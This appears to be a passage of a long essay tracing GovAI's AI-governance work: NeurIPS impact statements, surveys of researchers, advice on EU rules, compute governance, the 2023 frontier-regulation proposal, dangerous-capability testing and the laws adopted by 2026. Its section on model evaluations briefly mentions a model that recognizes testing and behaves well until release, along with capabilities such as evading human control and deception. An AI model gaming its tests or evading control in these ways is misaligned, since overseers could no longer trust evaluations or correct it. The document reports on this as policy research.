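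Prunkl and colleagues also thought that researchers had little incentive to write good statements. Researchers near a deadline will work on the paper instead, and those employed by a company may have reason to avoid mentioning the most serious risks. Bad statements could do harm by giving readers a false sense of security, or by suggesting that a paragraph at the end of a paper is enough to deal with ethics. Timing was another problem, because NeurIPS authors wrote their statements after finishing the research, whereas university ethics boards review a study before it starts.

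Reviewers might not agree on what is acceptable either. In 2015 a computer-networking conference considered a paper whose authors had measured internet censorship through thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge. After long debate, the committee published it with a note about the ethical problem. Studies have also found that university ethics boards differ widely in how they judge research.

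The article leaves open whether NeurIPS should have kept the requirement. It recommends that conferences explain the purpose of the statements, publish examples, train reviewers, bring in outside experts and give prizes for good statements. It warns that overly detailed guidance may lead researchers to copy standard phrases. It presents the difficulties as surmountable, but recommends that any requirement depend on continuing evidence that it does more good than harm.

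Some of that evidence came from the 2020 conference itself. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers, which averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, as the rules allowed for very theoretical work, though three-quarters of the theory papers did not. On average, a statement contained 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". Counting words is a crude measure, as the authors admit, since a writer can describe a benefit without using any of the listed words.

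A few authors took great care over their statements. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. But Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault in which just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on their statements. These results support the worry about incentives. They don't show whether better guidance would have helped, because the conference tried the separate statement for only one year.

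The conference had a separate procedure for papers that raised ethical concerns. If reviewers flagged a paper and its technical reviews were strong, it went to ethics advisers. The conference received over 9,400 full submissions in 2020, and Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of those and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

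In March 2021 the conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The checklist included questions about whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society, about a paper's limitations and about whether others could reproduce its results. Answering "no" was not in itself a ground for rejection. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that authors could use the extra page for something else.

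The organisers' reasons resemble the criticisms in the article by Prunkl, Anderljung, Dafoe and the others, dated about five weeks earlier, but this doesn't show that the article influenced them. The organisers also mention a survey of authors and a workshop on broader impacts held at the 2020 conference. GovAI had helped to organise that workshop, so the group may have had some influence that way. The idea of a separate statement survived. Jessica (2024) noted in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, a post on a statistics blog, that ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, had introduced its own requirement.

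### What machine-learning researchers thought

The impact statement relied on researchers' willingness to think about how others might use their work. Baobao Zhang, Anderljung, Lauren Kahn, Noemi Dreksler, Michael Horowitz and Dafoe had already surveyed a large group of researchers about such uses, partly because researchers could resist those they thought wrong. In 2018, over 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse images.

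The team contacted 3,030 researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, and 524 answered, a response rate of 17%. Those contacted either had papers at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in 2018, or had papers at those conferences in 2015 and had answered an earlier survey in 2016. The questions covered trust in companies, governments and other organisations, military uses of AI, safety research and the publication of potentially harmful work. The team published its main results in 2021.

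Respondents put the most trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries. The American public, whom Zhang and Dafoe had surveyed in 2018, trusted the military much more than the researchers did. Most researchers strongly opposed colleagues' work on lethal autonomous weapons, but fewer objected to other military uses, such as logistics software.

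About two-thirds of respondents thought the field should give safety research more priority, and a majority wanted machine-learning institutions to review potentially harmful research before publication. A few months after the survey, NeurIPS announced the impact statement, a much milder measure, and many authors spent less than an hour on theirs. People may have supported review in principle without wanting the extra work, although the two surveys didn't have the same respondents.

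The main reason for caution is the low response rate, because researchers who cared about ethics may have been more willing to answer. If so, the survey overstates the field's support for safety work. Including people from the 2016 survey made it easier to compare results over time, but those people had already shown they would answer such questions. The sample also covers only two conferences, and the survey took place before GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so it is better evidence about the field in 2019 than about what researchers think now.

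More recent surveys have found similar views on safety. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and published the results in October 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents broadly agreed that research to reduce the risks of AI deserved more priority. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

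Pew Research Center (2025) found that AI experts and the American public both worried that regulation would fall short, though the experts were far more enthusiastic about AI. Researchers' views also differ depending on where they work. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 25% of researchers in the AI industry would let companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were closer to the public, and were even more likely to say that a company should first get the creator's explicit permission.

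### Advice on a European law

The European Commission published a White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020 and asked for comments (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, 2020). The Commission wanted to impose requirements on "high-risk" uses of AI, which normally meant risky uses in risky sectors. GovAI replied in June with *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2020). The reply lists no individual authors, and Dafoe's name appears only in a footnote citing one of his earlier papers. GovAI's annual report credits the reply to Stefan Torges, Anderljung and the team.

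GovAI supported the general approach but wanted to change how the Commission measured risk. The White Paper's test was whether significant harm was likely. GovAI pointed out that this could miss disasters that were improbable but very severe, such as an accident involving AI in a nuclear power plant, and recommended that the Commission consider severity as well as probability. It also wanted the number of users to count, so that a system dealing with millions of Europeans every day would face more scrutiny than an otherwise similar one dealing with a few hundred once a week.

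GovAI suggested that the Commission consider harm to the public interest, because a social media algorithm might damage public debate without violating any particular person's rights. It added that such harm was hard to trace, and that claims about YouTube's algorithm radicalising its users had not so far held up on closer inspection.

GovAI proposed two further requirements for AI systems:

- Developers should test some systems together with the other systems they will interact with. GovAI's example was the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and American markets briefly lost about a trillion dollars.
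- Developers should disclose conflicts of interest, for instance when a virtual assistant recommends its maker's products although a better one is available.

GovAI agreed with the Commission that independent bodies should assess high-risk systems before they reached the market. It thought that companies' assessments of their own systems would be inadequate, given the potential for catastrophe, and would burden small firms. But it warned that nobody yet had good methods for testing whether AI was safe, and asked the Commission to fund research on testing, on making systems' decisions understandable, and on AI's effects on society. It also proposed regular reviews of the law and a shared database of AI accidents, with protection for companies worried about their reputations.

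Its international proposals were less specific. It suggested that the Commission bring together experts from rival countries, as the Pugwash conferences had done for American and Soviet scientists during the Cold War, and play a larger role in setting global technical standards. A planned European research centre could admit foreign partners, as the physics laboratory CERN does.

These recommendations are much more specific than the paragraph on regulation in Dafoe's agenda. But GovAI was commenting on a plan the Commission had already written, which dealt mainly with particular uses of AI. The submission came closest to discussing general-purpose systems where GovAI warned that a system used in many sectors might escape rules written for one sector at a time. In a footnote, GovAI cited GPT-3 as a sign that such systems might become more common.

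The other joint works gave policymakers evidence or gave researchers norms that they could largely ignore. Even the submission didn't propose what a company should have to do before training a very capable general-purpose model, or who should have the power to stop it.

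## From open questions to rules for frontier AI developers, 2021 to 2026

### The 2021 list of research ideas

In June 2021, nearly three years after the agenda, GovAI published *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, another guide for people looking for research questions. Anderljung and Alexis Carlier asked their colleagues what junior researchers could work on, and collected 18 proposals. Each has a named writer, and most include suggested methods, sources or arguments as well as questions. Waqar Zaidi, for example, proposed studying how much American nuclear strategists had influenced policy in the early Cold War, and named the people and institutions to start with. The projects would take from a few months to several years.

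Unlike Dafoe's agenda, which gave one person's view of the whole field, Anderljung and Carlier's list did not try to cover everything. But like Dafoe, they declined to call any idea a top priority.

Dafoe contributed no entry. Anderljung wrote eight and co-wrote a ninth with Alex Lintz. Some are close to subjects in the agenda. In one, Anderljung asked what would happen to diplomacy, policing and dictatorship if machines could read people's thoughts and emotions. In another, he asked how much a country gains from a national champion such as Airbus. Two others are closer to regulation. In the first, he asked whether California's AI rules would spread in the same way as its strict standards for cars, which spread across the United States, often because manufacturers found it cheaper to make one compliant car than two versions. In the second, he and Lintz proposed studying how AI companies had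 tried to govern themselves, for instance through ethics boards, and whether any of these efforts had worked.

Anderljung's four entries on computing power, or "compute", contain the most developed argument in the list. He expected powerful AI systems to need huge amounts of compute in the near term, especially if developers could keep improving their systems by making them larger. A government could try to oversee AI by monitoring talent, ideas, data or compute. He thought compute was the easiest of these to govern because it takes up space and uses energy, which makes it detectable, and because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips.

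He then asked whether chip companies and cloud providers should take more responsibility for what customers do with their products. They might have to check who their customers were, track how much compute each one had, and perhaps cap it. Small steps might change norms and make stricter measures easier later. But providers might resent the burden and resist further rules, overregulation could slow AI development in the country that tried it, and closer monitoring could threaten privacy. Anderljung guessed that it would be best to start with small, clear cases.

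He also described a proposal by Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge, for rules that become stricter as an actor gets access to more compute. Anyone with a large amount would have to report what they were using it for. False reports would be illegal, and a regulator would make spot checks.

One difficulty is that customers can switch providers. In early 2021 Amazon's cloud business dropped Parler, a social network that people had used to organise the storming of the US Capitol, but it was offline for only about a month before it found another provider. Anderljung took this as a reason for countries to coordinate. He added that controlling compute would do less good if small amounts were enough to cause great harm, if people could spread the work over many untraceable machines, or if most of the harm came from governments with their own compute.

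The entry on China summarises research from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank. Its researchers argued that China could not make the most advanced chips, and that the United States and its allies should use export controls on manufacturing equipment to keep China from gaining that ability. Anderljung's intuition was that America should use this power sparingly. He thought most of its value lay in making the two countries depend on each other and in letting America track where the chips went. He feared that American officials would overuse it and push China into building its own industry.

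These entries are still mostly questions. But unlike the agenda's paragraph on regulation, they identify which companies would have to act, what those companies might have to do and how a regulator could check that they had done it.

### Dafoe's move to DeepMind

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his position there. In *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI announced that it would leave the university and that Dafoe would stay on as a co-leader. It had already considered setting up a nonprofit, which would involve less administration, and most of its members worked elsewhere.

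A reader called ofer objected that a co-leader employed by DeepMind would have a severe conflict of interest in anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, about regulation. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and AI regulation can affect Alphabet's share price. Dafoe's own research agenda included the question of what legal tools a state could use to control AI companies, and ofer asked how Dafoe's new job would affect that research. Ofer later withdrew a claim that Alphabet was legally obliged to maximise its share price, but did not withdraw the objection.

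The reply came from someone at GovAI, probably Anderljung. He seems to have written the announcement too, since its writer promised to help set up the new organisation and left Anderljung off the list of colleagues who would be involved. The reply was that GovAI would continue to study regulation. Most of its work had been "fairly foundational", but in the past year or two more of it had offered concrete advice. The writer gave three reasons for this change:

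- The field was maturing.
- Policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI.
- Some people at GovAI were interested in doing more policy-relevant work.

To manage conflicts of interest, GovAI planned a board without a majority from industry, government or academia. It also planned to ask people to withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict, such as whether to publish a ranking of AI labs.

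GovAI later published a policy that gave Dafoe a smaller role than the announcement had suggested. Garfinkel, as director, had the final say on most decisions. Dafoe chaired the advisory board while working as DeepMind's Head of Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance. Anyone with a moderate or strong conflict had to withdraw from the decision. This rule helps when GovAI is deciding whether to publish a paper, but it helps less with ofer's worry about what GovAI might avoid doing, because it doesn't apply to awkward projects that nobody proposes.

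### The Policy Team

Anderljung spent much of 2022 on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, where he advised on Britain's approach to regulating AI. In August 2022 he announced that he would lead a new Policy Team at GovAI. The team would work out what governments and AI labs should do in the next few years to prepare for advanced AI, and would leave most of the lobbying to others.

The team began with three "bets", on compute governance, corporate governance and regulation. Lennart Heim specialised in compute governance and Jonas Schuett in corporate governance, which covers questions such as how a lab's board can oversee its managers. One question about regulation was whether rules should apply to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and which people can adapt to many tasks. One of the team's methods was to start from a desirable outcome, such as an effective international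 treaty, and work backwards to what governments should do now.

Anderljung told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that policy work had become easier because the problem was clearer. If the most capable systems need vast amounts of compute, policymakers know roughly what kind of system to watch, and only a handful of companies can build one. Governments had also started to act, so researchers could suggest improvements to an existing plan instead of choosing among everything a government might do. He mainly called for governments to regulate the most capable models, especially the next generation and perhaps the one after that.

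### The 2023 proposal

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, sets out this request in detail. It has 24 authors, and its notes credit Anderljung, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe with significant writing and research. Anderljung is listed first because the six main authors are in alphabetical order. Dafoe is not an author but is thanked in the acknowledgements for his input.

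The paper defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to "pose severe risks to public safety". Such capabilities include evading human control and helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because some of the proposed rules would apply before anyone had trained or tested the model.

Regulators would therefore need a way to identify these models in advance. One option is a threshold for the amount of compute used in training, such as 10^26 operations. A threshold is simple and objective, but it becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, after three years a developer could get the same performance with an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the rules would not apply. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold over time,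 but they don't settle on a definition.

They argue that frontier models raise three problems for regulators.

**Unexpected capabilities.** A model's average performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Anderljung gave the example of arithmetic in the interview. A language model may guess at sums for a long time, then learn a method and begin to get them right. Researchers dispute how common such jumps are. A model can also gain abilities after release, when users train it further, connect it to other software or find better ways of prompting it.

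Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around these safeguards. Developers also can't block every harmful use by blocking the capability behind it, because some capabilities have legitimate uses too. For example, a model that writes persuasive text is useful to both advertisers and propagandists.

**Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, which meant many more people could misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. Thieves could also steal a model before its release.

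Together, these problems are a good argument against relying only on rules for particular uses, such as those on which GovAI had advised the European Commission in 2020. A regulator can inspect a hospital that uses AI, but it has much less control over criminals and hostile governments that get hold of a model. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation has to begin while the developer is still building the model. They propose three building blocks:

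1. Experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would develop safety standards, which could later become law.
2. Developers would have to register and report on their work, so that regulators understood what was happening. Audits and protection for whistleblowers would help.
3. Governments would make sure that developers complied. They could start with voluntary certification, but would probably need a regulator with the power to impose fines, or a licensing system.

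The first standards would require developers to assess a model's risks, have outside experts examine it, and keep monitoring it after release. The results would determine how they could release it, as in this simplified version of the paper's scheme.

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology | Release it without further restrictions under these rules |
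| None found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that summarises research as well as a person but has no new insights | Keep it from high-risk parties and monitor it closely, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also help someone find pathogens that evade them | Check users' identities, prohibit some uses and monitor it strictly |
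| Severe risks that safeguards can't reduce enough | An assistant that can design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture | Don't release it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

Licensing was the most controversial proposal. A company would need government permission to release a frontier model widely, as a drug company does to sell a new medicine. It might also need a licence to develop the model, on the grounds that thieves could steal it, or the company could use it internally, long before release. To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it had good security and had assessed the risks before starting to train. Anderljung and colleagues compare this licence to the special permission American law requires for flying experimental aircraft.

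"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) doesn't recommend licensing the models of that time, because licensing them might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It considers licences justified only if there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods seem inadequate, and it leaves open which agency should issue them.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The scheme depends on tests that can detect a dangerous model, and the paper acknowledges that these were at an early stage. Two months earlier, Anderljung, Dafoe and 19 others had published a paper on such tests. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) recommends testing whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it tends to do so. Extreme harm here means, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper lists nine dangerous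 capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons and building other AI systems.

Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb is to assume that someone will misuse the model or that its goals are harmful, and to treat it as highly dangerous if its abilities would then be sufficient for extreme harm. They recommend that developers test smaller models before a big training run and repeat the tests during the run. If the results are worrying, developers should delay or pause training, change their methods or build a weaker model. In a mature system, a risky training run could require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. This proposal, which Dafoe co-authored, is close to a development licence.

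A model with one of the nine capabilities, recognizing when people are testing it, could undermine the tests by behaving well until its release.

Shevlane and colleagues also leave out structural risks, because these depend heavily on society and tests of a model reveal little about them. Dafoe had stressed such risks in his 2020 essay. Anderljung had told forum readers that structural risks probably made up most of the risk from AI, in which case even excellent tests of models would miss most of it.

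### Objections to licensing

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher thanked in *Frontier AI Regulation*, criticised proposals like that paper's at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published in July 2023. Howard (2023) argued that strict licensing and surveillance would probably fail or make matters worse by concentrating power in a few hands. He preferred open models, which anyone can download and study, because more people could then find threats and develop defences, as they do in computer security. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk applications and hold the people responsible for them liable.

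Anderljung and colleagues agree that open models can be a public good, since they lower costs and let academics check companies' work. But they think developers should hold back the most capable ones until they can show that release is safe. They compare this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the company has fixed it. The comparison is imperfect because that secrecy can end once the flaw is fixed, while a dangerous model may never become safe to release. Still, developers have good reason to test a model before release, because they can't recall it once people have downloaded it. Howard's alternative works better against businesses that a court can reach than against anonymous criminals.

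The danger of concentrated power is harder to address. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that licensing could strengthen licensed companies, and that a government could abuse its control over AI. They suggest subsidies for smaller developers, action against companies that abuse their dominance, and wide access to low-risk systems. These measures might help, but a government would have to adopt them alongside the licensing law, and large companies would have reason to oppose some of them.

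A related worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the agency meant to regulate it. AI regulators are especially vulnerable because much of the expertise is inside the companies. Anderljung and colleagues recommend hiring independent experts, consulting many interest groups, and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. At least six of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which gave critics another reason for suspicion. The paper notes that the authors weren't speaking for their employers. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* (2023) pointed out that some of the big companies' challengers also wanted the government to intervene, so a company that supports rules isn't necessarily trying to capture the regulator.

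### From proposals to law

Anderljung continued to argue for rules on developers. In *Frontier AI Regulation: Safeguards Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), he and Korinek called for strong oversight, transparent reporting and better risk management for the most advanced systems. According to his GovAI profile, he was also a vice-chair in the group that wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The code gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Several people shared the drafting, so his role alone doesn't show which provisions were his.

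Anderljung's fullest recent statement on regulation is *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study of British policy. In 2023 he and his co-authors had been concerned mainly with the next generation of models, but to Ritchie and colleagues existing frontier systems already seemed powerful enough to justify their own rules. They suggested an independent regulator and legal obligations for the companies that develop these systems. The government's AI Security Institute would remain separate and provide expertise. They answered the objection that this would hurt economic growth by saying that most of the gains would probably come from using AI, not from developing it. But they warned that strict British rules might deny people useful technology without doing much to reduce risk worldwide.

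One of the more recent papers on Anderljung's GovAI profile proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims. Another examines companies that judge a model's risk by comparing it with rival models. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the concern that such a company could weaken its safeguards because a competitor had released something dangerous. This resembles the race that Dafoe described in 2018. The profile calls Anderljung Director of Policy and Research, but GovAI's *Team* page, which seems to be newer, lists him as Principal Researcher.

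By late 2026, parts of all three building blocks were law in the EU. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But the scope of the reporting rule is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and suggests that this uncertainty may be part of the reason.

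California passed a narrower law in 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Neither law requires a licence to train or release a model.

The US Congress had not passed a comparable law when Just Security reviewed the subject in 2026. Bills had stalled in committee, and the Trump administration wanted to prevent states from regulating frontier development. In June the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, two members of Congress circulated a bipartisan draft bill, and OpenAI published a plan for federal rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) discusses all three.

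Britain had not adopted the kind of regulator that Ritchie and colleagues proposed. In October, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. But these limits don't protect British people from models built abroad. *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested applying a country's rules to any model that people there can use, so that developers couldn't avoid them by moving.
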